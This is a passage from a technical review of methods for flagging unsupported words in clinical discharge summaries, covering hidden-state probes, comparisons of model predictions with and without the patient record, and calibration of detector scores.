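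Villuri and colleagues provide the clearest case of a probe detecting a real judgement. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions did not follow. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on types of argument not used to train it, compared with 0.76 for word overlap. On maze problems too long for the model to solve, the probe performed close to chance, which suggests that a probe can detect a judgement only if the model has computed one.

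This task resembles checking a note against a record, because the evidence is in the supplied text. But the hidden state was hardly necessary. The model always answered "yes" because the logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no", but the size of the difference already had an AUROC of 0.89. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008. A team should therefore compare any probe with the model's yes-or-no logits, preferably on documents as long as the ones it wants to check.

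### Probes for support in a source text

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on facts about the world and explicitly did not target contradictions of a supplied document. Oxycodone is a real drug that patients commonly take after surgery, so such a probe may not flag a summary that mentions it in error. Detecting the error requires comparing the summary with this patient's record.

Probes for that purpose predate the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained them on three tasks in which a model had to stay faithful to a source. On two of the three, the probes marked unfaithful spans at least as well as an expert annotator. They reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. However, they transferred poorly between tasks and from planted errors to errors that models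 made naturally. Planting errors in hospital notes is an easy way to test a probe, but a probe trained on those errors may therefore detect natural ones poorly.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) use a separate model to read the source, the question and the finished response, without generating any text. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the response and apply a logistic classifier to the average. On RAGTruth, probes on four such models had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. When the same models were asked whether any part of the response lacked support, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. So on realistic documents, unlike in the logic task, the hidden state held much information that the yes-or-no answer did not.

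Summaries were the hardest of the three tasks in RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.770 to 0.838. The method produces one score for the whole response, and averaging can hide a single wrong drug. Adding this score to that of a separate span-marking detector raised the detector's AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924, but only for deciding whether a response contained an error. The program cuts off everything beyond 4,096 tokens, and the response comes last, so a long patient record would push out the text to be checked.

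The evidence for probes is less encouraging at the level of single tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.543 to 0.574 for linear probes on RAGTruth responses from Mistral-7B. A set of 33 features that required no access to hidden states reached 0.770 to 0.833, and adding the hidden states lowered that score. In a further test on Llama 2 7B, no probe on any of the 32 layers worked token by token.

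Averaging may explain part of the difference, since a signal too weak to identify one token can become clear over a hundred. The number of inputs may also matter. The Mistral probes combined four layers into 16,384 numbers per token, while Rathmayr and colleagues reduced each averaged hidden state to 512 numbers. Without such a restriction, their probes' AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on new responses. The restriction cut this gap to about 0.01.

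This problem is worse for clinical probes. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled responses, while the two sets of discharge summaries by Hegselmann and colleagues contain 200 summaries and 400 marked spans in total. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has ten times as many weights as there are spans, so it could easily fit peculiarities of those few patients. A team with so little data would have to compress the hidden states heavily, or train first on a larger dataset such as RAGTruth and then check how much of the performance carries over to clinical notes.

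## Comparing predictions with and without the patient record

A model may give a word in a summary a high probability because the patient's record supports it, or because the word is common in similar notes. To help separate the two cases, a program can run the model over the summary twice, once with the record and once without it, and compare each word's two probabilities. A supported word should be much more likely with the record.

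Xiao and colleagues base Reverse Probing on this comparison. Their program takes up to several hundred measurements at each token, and a classifier trained on the annotated discharge summaries combines them into one score. The program also reduces each hidden-state vector to three numbers.

### The change in a token's probability

Let $p_t(y_t)$ be the probability of the summary's actual token at position $t$ when the input includes the record, and $p_t^-(y_t)$ its probability when the input has only the summary so far. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the token and the record is the difference between the two log probabilities:

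$$\mathrm{PMI}_t = \log p_t(y_t) - \log p_t^-(y_t).$$

It is positive if the record makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. All values in this table are invented.

| Token in the summary | Probability without record | Probability with record | PMI | PMI divided by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amiodarone", a drug that the record names | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 6.66 |
| "25" mg of metoprolol, when the record gives no dose | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
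| "81" mg of aspirin, when the record has 300 mg | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 | −0.65 |
| "of" | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The record makes "amiodarone" 30 times as likely, so its PMI is 3.40, the natural logarithm of 30. The record hardly changes the probability of "25", so the model must be relying on something else to predict it. If the model assigned this common dose higher probabilities, 0.70 without the record and 0.72 with it, the surprisal of "25" given the record would be 0.33, lower than the 0.51 for "amiodarone". Surprisal alone would then make the undocumented dose look safer than the documented drug, but the PMI of "25" would still be only 0.03.

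The word "of" also has a PMI close to zero, because the grammar already makes it almost certain. A threshold on PMI alone would therefore flag much of the ordinary text. Xiao and colleagues also divide PMI by the token's surprisal with the record, which separates "of" (0.51) from "25" (0.06). For near-certain words, however, this ratio depends on tiny differences in probability. The ratio has no upper limit, as the value for "amiodarone" shows, although their appendix gives its range as −1 to 1.

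*REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) uses almost the same quantity. It divides a token's log probability with the retrieved documents by its log probability without them, and flags tokens with a high ratio. In this example, the ratios would be 0.13 for "amiodarone", 0.95 for "25" and 2.86 for "81". The paper describes a higher ratio as a sign of stronger influence from the documents, but this is true only if the documents make the token less likely. Apart from the effect of a small constant in the formula, the ratio ranks tokens in the reverse order of PMI divided by surprisal.

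*Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) made this kind of comparison before today's chat models existed. It trains two text generators on the same data and gives only one of them the source. When writing a biography, the model without the source gives every birth month roughly the same probability, while the model with the source puts nearly all the probability on one month, provided the source lists it. If the text then contains something else, the model without the source often predicts it better, because the other model has moved its probability to words related to the source. The paper counts the tokens that the model with the source gets wrong and the other model predicts better, then divides by the length of the text. A single current language model can make both sets of predictions, once with the patient record in its input and once without it.

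### Where the comparison misleads

The record does not always raise the probability of a supported token by much. Suppose the record lists hypertension, and the summary mentions it after listing two blood pressure tablets. The model might give "hypertension" a probability of 0.70 without the record and 0.75 with it. The token's PMI is then 0.07, the same as for the undocumented metoprolol dose.

Repetition has a similar effect. Both passes include the summary written so far, which makes a second mention of amiodarone easy to predict without the record. If the record raises its probability only from 0.85 to 0.90, its PMI is 0.06. The later pieces of a long drug name also gain little from the record, because the earlier pieces already make them easy to predict.

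Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, try to correct for this by comparing hidden states. They subtract the hidden state without the documents from the hidden state with them, which gives a difference $\Delta h_t$ for each token. They then calculate how much of the documents' influence could have come through earlier tokens in the answer, and subtract that as well:

$$c_t = \Delta h_t - \sum_{j<t} a_{tj}\,\Delta h_j,$$

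where $a_{tj}$ is the attention from token $t$ to the earlier token $j$. A classifier receives both $\Delta h_t$ and $c_t$. In one of their examples, without $c_t$ the classifier gave high scores to supported words whose evidence had already appeared earlier in the answer.

The opposite error occurs if the record makes an unsupported word more likely just by introducing a topic. A record of heart surgery could raise the probability of "metoprolol" from 0.01 to 0.15 without mentioning the drug. The PMI would be 2.71, not far below that of a documented drug. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) identifies this as one of the method's main failures and stresses that text can depend on a source without being supported by it. The comparison also cannot detect a mistake that the summary copies from the record.

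Removing the record also shortens the input and shifts every later token to an earlier position, which can change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to whether the record supports the summary. At the start of a summary, the model has no information about the patient without the record, so including it raises the probability of almost any medical detail. Near the end, the preceding summary text supplies much of the context, and the increase for a similar detail may be smaller. Replacing the record with another patient's record of similar length in the second pass, rather than removing it, could control for some of this.

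Bouke tested the comparison without training on six open models, averaging PMI over each sentence. On 240 held-out answers from RAGTruth, the AUROC for finding unsupported sentences was 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the model. Perplexity, which uses only the pass with the source, reached 0.597 to 0.666. A 14-billion-parameter model that judged each sentence directly reached 0.853. The comparison was weaker (0.603) on a set of short answers. Many of these answered questions about biomedical research, which a model can often answer from memory. A discharge summary mixes patient-specific facts, which no model can know in advance, with standard advice that any model could predict.

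In the same experiment, giving each sentence its own average score raised the AUROC on RAGTruth by 0.057 compared with giving every sentence the average for the whole answer. Bouke also removed one passage of the source at a time to find the passage that most affected each sentence. Three annotators examined 120 supported sentences and judged that this passage at least partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases, so a reviewer could start checking there.

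### How Reverse Probing works

The program first gives the model the Brief Hospital Course followed by the summary, then the summary alone. Teacher forcing supplies the next-token distribution at every position in each pass, and the model's weights do not change. The program also computes a third distribution from an input containing only the marker that opens a document. This distribution shows how common a token is in general.

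PMI describes only the token that the summary contains. Two other measures compare the distributions as a whole:

$$\Delta H_t = H(p_t^-) - H(p_t), \qquad \Delta E_t = E_t - E_t^-.$$

The first, $\Delta H_t$, is the fall in entropy when the model has the record. If the probabilities of three possible doses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the record and 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 with it, entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.11, so $\Delta H_t$ is 0.92. A value near zero means the record did not help the model narrow down the next token. Xiao and colleagues interpret such a token as predicted from the surrounding text alone, and so fluent but not grounded in the record.

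The second measure is the change in the energy score. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41. If the record raises the first logit to 6, the energy becomes −6.01 and $\Delta E_t$ is −3.60. The energy also changes when every logit rises equally, even though the probabilities stay the same, so Xiao and colleagues are not quite accurate when they describe this measure as the shift in the entire output distribution.

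Like entropy itself, $\Delta H_t$ and $\Delta E_t$ do not depend on which token the summary contains. On their own, they can show that the record offers little guidance at that point in the text, but they cannot show that a particular number is wrong. To detect a wrong number, the classifier needs PMI, the token's own probability or its rank among the alternatives.

The program also measures how much attention goes to the record. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it adds the weights that position $t$ gives to all positions in the record:

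$$A_t^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{j \in \text{record}} a_{tj}^{(\ell,h)}.$$

One measure is the share of a head's attention that goes to the record. If the head gives weights totalling 0.7 to the record and 0.3 to the summary so far, this share is 0.7. Other measures describe how widely the head spreads its attention, how far its pattern changes from one layer to the next, and how much information from the record could have reached the current position through all the layers so far. The last measure, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, because each token also keeps its previous state, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together.

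*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar signal before Reverse Probing. It calculates the average attention per source token and per generated token, then divides the first by the sum of the two. Averaging accounts for length, whereas the sum used in Reverse Probing will tend to fall as the summary grows and takes up more of the attention. A linear classifier used this ratio for all 1,024 heads of a Llama 2 model. After training on question answering, it distinguished unsupported spans in news summaries with an AUROC of 0.853 when given the span boundaries. With fixed windows of eight tokens instead, its AUROC fell to 0.661, and classifiers on hidden states reached at most 0.583.

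*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) applies the attention signal to clinical text, including summaries of MIMIC-IV records. It calculates the share of attention that goes to the source at each token and averages it over each sentence. It also separately checks whether the source implies the sentence, because attention alone does not establish that the source supports it.

Most of the remaining measurements in Reverse Probing describe the token's surroundings and the hidden states. The program averages the probabilities of neighbouring tokens on both sides, which partly compensates for teacher forcing's use of only the preceding words. For each hidden state, it records the vector's length, the mean and standard deviation of its entries, and how much it changes between layers. It also records how common the word is and whether a medical dictionary tool recognises it.

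Xiao and colleagues tested sets of 93, 120 and 204 features, plus a larger set whose size depended on the model. This set had 454 features for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 886 for models with 70 billion. The groups listed in the appendix add up to only 408 and 840 features, 46 fewer than stated in each case. The published code should show which features they used.

The last step is to train a classifier on the experts' marks. The main classifiers, XGBoost and CatBoost, add up many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. A tree can handle a low PMI differently depending on other features. For example, it can flag a word with a PMI of 0.07 if the word was only 28% likely without the record, but not flag one with a PMI of 0.01 if that word was already 97% likely. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so it cannot make this distinction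 without an extra feature that combines PMI with the probability.

### Results on discharge summaries

Xiao and colleagues tested three general models and three with additional biomedical training. They trained on 80% of the hospital course and summary pairs and tested on the other 20%, or about 20 summaries from each dataset. For each model, the table compares the AUPRC of Reverse Probing with that of the strongest of eight other methods. Chance AUPRC is about 0.07 for doctor-written summaries and 0.02 for model-written ones.

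| Model | Doctor-written, best other method | Doctor-written, Reverse Probing | Model-written, best other method | Model-written, Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

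On doctor-written summaries, the method's AUPRC is 2.9 to 6.6 times that of the best other method. In the same table, the ratio for model-written summaries is only about 1.1 to 2.1. The paper's conclusion gives the higher range without saying that it applies only to doctor-written summaries, although a hospital is more likely to use the method on model-written text.

Mistral-7B has the best F1 in the main results, at 0.55 on doctor-written summaries with XGBoost. It reaches 0.39 on model-written ones with CatBoost. If precision and recall are equal, the method would flag about 73 of every 1,000 tokens in doctor-written summaries. Of these, 40 would be unsupported and 33 would be false alarms, and the method would miss another 33 unsupported tokens. In model-written summaries, it would flag about 20 tokens per 1,000, and only eight of them would be unsupported.

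The paper's summary table is described as reporting the best classifier's result with the largest feature set, but two of its figures do not fit. For Llama-3.1-8B on model-written summaries, the table gives 0.276, which in the full results comes from the set of 204 features. The best result with the largest set is 0.225. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the table gives CatBoost's 0.207, although XGBoost reached 0.216 with the same features. The first discrepancy makes the method look better and the second slightly worse. Neither changes which method comes first, but both are larger than some of the differences between models.

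The test sets are too small to support fine distinctions, with about 57 unsupported spans in the doctor-written summaries and 23 in the model-written ones, and Xiao and colleagues do not give confidence intervals. With Llama-3.1-70B, the advantage on model-written summaries is 0.194 against 0.183, which a few disputed labels could reverse. They mention five-fold cross-validation "on test sets", which could mean that every summary served as test data once or that they divided the 20 test summaries further. The first would be much stronger evidence. On doctor-written summaries, the gap is so large for all six models that chance is unlikely to explain it.

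### Labels and the second pass

Reverse Probing compares passes with and without the record, and it is trained on the experts' error marks. None of the other eight methods is trained on marked errors, and only semantic entropy probes involve a trained classifier at all. Because Reverse Probing differs from the other methods in both ways, the table does not show why it does better.

Adapting the other methods to finished summaries may also have weakened them. For semantic entropy, Xiao and colleagues asked the model to explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. They expect doubtful content to produce more varied explanations, but a clear sentence about an undocumented drug could easily produce ten with the same meaning. Their comparison did not include a probe trained on the same labels, or a model asked directly to find unsupported words.

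Furumai and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, although they used general questions instead of clinical notes. Their data came from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with 4,530 answers for training and 900 for testing. All their trained detectors learned from the same human marks. The table shows average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, when Qwen3-8B processed the answers.

| Detector | Average precision |
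|---|---|
| Surprisal with the documents, no training | 0.05 |
| Trained probe on hidden states, documents present | 0.42 |
| Trained classifier on the hidden-state difference $\Delta h$ | 0.47 |
| The same with the correction $c$ for earlier tokens | 0.53 |
| The same with smoothed scores | 0.59 |

Training on labels accounts for most of the improvement. Comparing the two passes and correcting for earlier tokens also help, adding 0.05 and a further 0.06 to the trained probe's AUROC. The probe's AUROC of 0.88 conflicts with the near-chance results for linear probes in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. That experiment used only responses from Mistral-7B, while Furumai and colleagues used answers from several models, so their probes may have partly learned to recognise which models make more errors.

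The final gain comes from smoothing, which could harm a clinical detector. Smoothing assumes a 99.3% chance that each token has the same label as its neighbour. This suits long unsupported passages, but the average unsupported span in the doctor-written discharge summaries is about three words long. If one wrong digit scores 0.99 and all the tokens around it score 0.1, smoothing with this setting lowers the digit's score to about 0.006. Furumai and colleagues present the setting as adjustable, and a hospital would need to choose a much lower value.

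Reverse Probing's own results also suggest that labels matter more than the second pass. Logistic regression puts almost no weight on the features that compare the two passes, but it still reaches an AUPRC of 0.36 with BioMistral-7B and 0.44 with OpenBioLLM-8B on doctor-written summaries. The best other methods reach 0.13 with each model. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the features already contain the signal. It does show that the result doesn't require a complex classifier, but logistic regression also uses the expert labels.

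With Mistral-7B and XGBoost, adding more comparisons between the passes also raises the AUPRC on doctor-written summaries only slightly. The AUPRC is 0.465 with 93 features, which already include $\Delta E$, and 0.489 with 204 features, which add PMI, several measures of entropy change and more attention features. It rises to 0.602 with the largest set, which adds measurements of the hidden states and attention from every layer but no new comparison between the passes.

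Even so, $\Delta E$ is the most consistently useful single feature. It is among XGBoost's top 20 in 47 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and feature set, and among CatBoost's in all 48. The average probability of nearby tokens comes second. But the score depends on many weak signals, since $\Delta E$ accounts for an average of only 2.65% of the total improvement XGBoost attributes to its features, and 5.12% for CatBoost. If all features contributed equally, each would account for 1.1% in the smallest set and about 0.2% in the set of 454.

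The prominence of $\Delta E$ is surprising, because it cannot distinguish a correct dose from a wrong one at the same position. It may be prominent because few of the marked spans contradict the record, and most are facts that the record does not mention. A feature that identifies passages where the record gives the model little guidance would find many of these, but might miss a wrong number in a well-documented sentence. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse results by type of error, so this explanation is untested.

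Feature importance also does not measure how much performance would fall without a feature, since other features may carry the same information. The direct test would be to remove every feature that depends on the second pass, retrain the classifier and compare the results. Xiao and colleagues do not report this test, although it would need no new annotation or model runs. It would also be useful to compare against a classifier that saw only the words of the summary. Doctors tend to add certain kinds of information from elsewhere in the chart, such as home medication, and a classifier might learn to recognise those topics without using the record.

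Bouke's results suggest that the value of the comparison also depends on which other fact-checking methods are available. Adding his features to weaker methods raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on RAGTruth. The features did not improve the direct judgements of a 14-billion-parameter model or a specialised fact-checker that read the whole source. Those methods score sentences, so a hospital could use one to select suspicious sentences and then use a token-level score to find the words likely to be wrong.

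### Why larger and biomedical models did worse

The two 70-billion-parameter models had the lowest AUPRC on both datasets. By contrast, Obeso and colleagues had found that larger models made better detectors when they used probes on full hidden states. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are overconfident whatever the context, which would shrink the differences between supported and unsupported tokens. They also suggest that the signal in larger models is spread across more layers and that their program samples too few of them.

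Measuring too few layers cannot fully explain the result, because Llama-3.1-70B reaches only 0.39 even with the largest feature set, which includes hidden-state measurements from all 80 layers. However, the program measures attention to the record in only six individual heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in the 70B models. Reducing each hidden state to three numbers may also discard more information in a large model, which would help explain why probes that use the full vector do better on larger models. The number of features is probably not the cause, because the large models do worse even with 93 features.

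Each biomedical model does worse than its general counterpart on doctor-written summaries, for example 0.55 for BioMistral-7B against 0.60 for Mistral-7B. Xiao and colleagues propose that medical training makes a model confident about medical statements in general, so its predictions depend less on the record. They do not test this directly, and the pattern is less clear on model-written summaries, where both OpenBioLLM models score slightly higher than the corresponding Llama models in the summary table. Mistral-7B is also a base model, without the additional training that turns a model into an assistant, and this difference could affect the scores as much as the medical training does. Still, the results show that a hospital should not assume a medical model will be the better checker.

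### What it costs to run

Reverse Probing processes 100 summaries in under 20 minutes on one Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Xiao and colleagues give a figure of 7 to 8 hours for methods that sample many answers. Reverse Probing is faster because it generates no text and needs only two passes per summary, whatever the length. Each summary takes less than 12 seconds on average, so a hospital could run the check before a clinician opens the draft.

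The comparison is fair for semantic entropy, which has to generate new samples for every summary. It is less fair for semantic entropy probes, which Xiao and colleagues place in the same slow group even though the probes need samples only for training. Reverse Probing also requires one-off work, since the doctor-written dataset alone took more than 60 hours of annotators' time.

The times are also for short records, because the doctor-written dataset leaves out long hospital courses. Attention computation grows roughly with the square of the input length, and the program has to extract attention weights from many layers. Checking a summary against the whole chart would therefore take much longer, but it would avoid flagging facts that appear elsewhere in the notes.

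### Whose uncertainty, and whether the method is the first

The models in the experiment only read summaries that doctors or other models had written, and the same sentence can receive six different scores from six models. "Reader's reaction" would therefore describe the signals better than "self-uncertainty", although Xiao and colleagues describe the score as a form of self-assessment by the model. They concede that their metrics partly overlap with hallucination detection but say their aim is different.

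A hospital also cannot assume that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a word is unsupported. The classifier produces scores between 0 and 1, but Xiao and colleagues report only how well it ranks and flags tokens, not its calibration error or Brier score.

The Reverse Probing paper also describes its method as the first uncertainty framework specialised for clinical summarisation and the first to work at token level on clinical text. Most of the method's components have precedents. *Controlled Hallucinations* compared predictions with and without a source in 2020. In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on human labels for each token of news summaries. They also pointed out that feeding an existing text back through the model can recover the hidden states. Piya and Beheshti had already used a token-level attention score on clinical summaries, but they flagged whole sentences. The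 new contribution appears to be combining these signals in a classifier that learns from experts' marks on individual words of clinical summaries.

Xiao and colleagues note that rare errors can make AUROC look too favourable, so they use AUPRC as their main measure. They calculate word frequencies over all the summaries, including the test portion, but explain that this does not use the experts' labels. They acknowledge that both datasets come from the same collection of hospital notes, and that the method may not work on other documents such as radiology reports or progress notes. They do not address the advantage that expert labels give their method over the ones they compare it with.

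## Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

A score can rank tokens perfectly and still be wrong as a probability. Suppose a detector gives every unsupported token a score of 0.4 and every supported token 0.3. Its AUROC is 1, but the true shares of unsupported tokens at those scores are 100% and 0%. Ranking is enough to show a reader the ten most doubtful words in a note, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its flags will be right needs calibrated probabilities. The usual remedy is post-hoc calibration, which learns to convert the scores into probabilities without changing the detector. It needs labelled examples that the detector did not see in training.

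### Temperature, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant, $T$. With two options and logits of 2 and 0, the first option has a probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The best $T$ is the value that gives the correct answers in the calibration set the highest probability. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that there is a single best value as long as the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain. This can easily happen by luck with a small calibration set, and one safeguard they give is to forbid temperatures below 1.

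Temperature scaling never changes which option is most likely, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear method with this property. With two options, it also keeps all the examples in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. With a whole vocabulary, the order can change. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.65 and seven alternatives with 0.05 each, while a token elsewhere in the note has 0.60 and a single alternative with 0.40. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities become 0.34 and 0.55, so the first token now ranks below the second. The AUROC should be measured again after rescaling next-token distributions.

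A detector that gives each token one score distinguishes only two classes, supported and unsupported. Temperature scaling converts its logit $z$ to $\sigma(z/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature scaling cannot fully correct scores that are too high across the board. For example, a team might count each unsupported token ten times in training because such tokens are rare. A token whose true probability of being unsupported is 0.2 would then score about 0.71, and no temperature could bring it below 0.5.

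Platt scaling can correct this because it also shifts the logit:

$$p = \sigma(az + c).$$

Training the detector with tenfold weights adds about 2.3 to each logit, and setting $c$ to −2.3 removes that shift. A program fits $a$ and $c$ to the calibration labels. The ranking of the tokens by score and the AUROC don't change as long as $a$ is positive. The method assumes the right correction follows an S-shaped curve and works poorly if the true curve has a different shape.

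Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of error. It sorts the examples by score and merges neighbours wherever the observed error rate would otherwise fall as the score rises. In the earlier ten-token AUROC example, the unsupported tokens scored 0.8 and 0.4, and the supported ones scored 0.9 and seven values of 0.3 or less. Isotonic regression merges the top three tokens, two of which are unsupported, and gives each a probability of 0.67. The other seven get a probability of zero. These probabilities match the error rates in the ten tokens exactly, but seven examples are far too few to justify complete certainty about new ones. The method can also give tokens with different scores the same probability, and these ties usually reduce discrimination slightly on new data.

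*Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics*, a small medical example of the trade-off, uses a classifier to distinguish active brain tumours from the effects of treatment. Log loss in the table is average cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

| Calibration | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.229 | 0.275 | 0.650 |
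| Platt | 0.887 | 0.132 | 0.084 | 0.407 |
| Isotonic | 0.871 | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.611 |

Isotonic regression is slightly better on two measures but much worse on log loss, probably because it gave some patients probabilities close to 0 or 1 that turned out to be wrong. *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate* found a similar problem in lymphoma, where isotonic regression lowered the average calibration error of three models but raised the largest error in any bin. The worst errors were at high predicted values, where there were few positive examples to learn from. A detector of unsupported words also has few positive examples at high scores, and those are the scores that trigger flags.

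Platt scaling can fail too. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, which predicts outcomes such as death from sepsis, calibrated its label probabilities on only 10 to 50 patients. The raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and very poorly calibrated. Platt scaling improved the Brier score but compressed the probabilities into a narrow range. This made them less useful for treatment decisions than the raw ones on two of the three datasets. Beta calibration, a similar method with a third fitted parameter, gave the best overall results.

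### A separate temperature for each token

A single temperature for a whole text is a compromise between very different tokens. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that few tokens in ordinary prose contain answers or facts, so the other tokens largely determine the best single temperature. Their method adds a layer to the model that uses the last hidden state at each position to predict a temperature for that position. When the model's most likely token is wrong, training pushes the distribution towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the candidate tokens at any position.

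With Llama-2-7B-Chat on the MMLU exam questions, the calibration error was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with token-specific temperatures. The training data were general instructions and answers, unrelated to the exam. Token-specific temperatures helped less on trivia questions with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where a single temperature had already cut the error from 0.150 to 0.065 and token-specific ones reached 0.061.

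These models are old, and the method corrects the probability of the next word, not the probability that a patient's record supports that word. But the same idea applies to a support score. Since models tend to be more certain about digits than about ordinary words, a team could fit one Platt curve for numbers, another for drug names and a third for everything else. However, the doctor-written discharge summaries contain 34 unsupported medications and only seven unsupported numbers, which are too few to fit a separate curve for numbers.

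### From tokens to words and claims

Clinicians check whole statements, so the problem of combining several token scores into one for a word comes up again for claims. Suppose a claim has five tokens, and their calibrated probabilities of being unsupported are 0.30 for the dose and 0.02 for each of the others. There are three common ways to combine them. The mean is 0.08, which hides the doubtful dose. The maximum is 0.30. The product rule multiplies the chances that each token is supported and subtracts the result from 1:

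$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) = 1 - 0.98^4 \times 0.70 = 0.35.$$

The product rule is exact if the errors are independent, but the tokens of one word are usually either all supported or all unsupported. If this holds for a four-token drug name and each token has a 0.30 probability of being unsupported, the probability that the name is unsupported is also 0.30, whereas the product rule gives 0.76. In general, the probability that at least one token is unsupported lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of the probabilities, which is 0.30 to 0.38 for the five-token claim.

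The maximum is a less cautious estimate than this suggests, because real scores contain noise and a long claim has more chances to contain a falsely high score. If 2% of supported tokens get a score of 0.9 by mistake, about a third of fully supported 20-token claims will contain at least one such token, and the maximum would give those claims a 90% chance of being wrong.

Experiments have not found a rule for combining token scores that always works best. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) compares the least confident short stretch of a response with the sentence that has the lowest average confidence. On SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, the short stretch had an AUROC of 0.78 and the sentence 0.60. On RAGTruth the order reversed, with 0.59 for the short stretch and 0.67 for the sentence. RAGTruth is closer to checking a clinical summary, but both scores there are weak. *LoRU*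 (2026), which compares ways of selecting and weighting tokens in reasoning tasks, also finds no strategy that is best in every case.

Whichever rule a team picks, the combined score needs its own calibration, because combining calibrated token scores does not generally produce a calibrated claim score. The team should compute the combined score for every claim in the calibration set, label each claim as supported or not, and fit the Platt curve to those pairs. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) follows this order. A language model splits the response into claims of at most 15 words, a second step scores each claim, and temperature or Platt scaling calibrates the claim scores. If the program needs a score for the whole response, it then takes the mean or minimum of the calibrated scores. A hospital that sends whole notes back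 for review should also calibrate the whole-note scores against labels for whole notes.

Claims from one note resemble each other, so the calibration and test sets should contain different patients. The resemblance also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of claims, since a few hundred claims may come from 20 summaries that describe only 20 patients.

### When errors become rarer

Calibration also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a team calibrates its detector on the doctor-written summaries, where 7.33% of tokens are unsupported, and then uses it on the model-written ones, where the share is 2.05%. If $\pi$ is the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from

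$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

The last fraction is 0.26 here, so a token with a calibrated probability of 0.50 on doctor-written text should have 0.21 on model-written text, and one with 0.80 should have 0.51. The correction does not change the ranking, so a team that monitors only AUROC would not notice the problem. The team can estimate the new prevalence by labeling a modest random sample of the new notes.

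The formula assumes that the number of errors has changed but that supported and unsupported tokens each still get the same range of scores. If a new model or note type also brings different kinds of error, the team needs enough new labels to refit the whole curve. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) shows how far calibration can shift with the test cases. The researchers wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners has no brain, so a brain haemorrhage is impossible. Physicians averaged 66% and the best model 52%. The models' Brier scores were much worse than on standard clinical questions, and the models remained overconfident.

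### A low calibration error from a useless score

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, report a real case in which the calibration error depended almost entirely on prevalence. They converted vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments for 660 hospital patients into text and asked Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Chat whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure. The models could answer "A. Yes" or "B. No", and softmax over the two logits gave a probability. Physicians had established the true diagnoses by reviewing charts.

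The token-based probabilities always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so every patient got almost the same score. The average AUROC was 0.499 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.519). Yet the calibration error for sepsis was only 0.07 for both models. If all scores fall into one bin, the calibration error is the gap between the average score and the prevalence. The table compares this gap, for a constant score of 0.33, with the errors that Gao and colleagues report.

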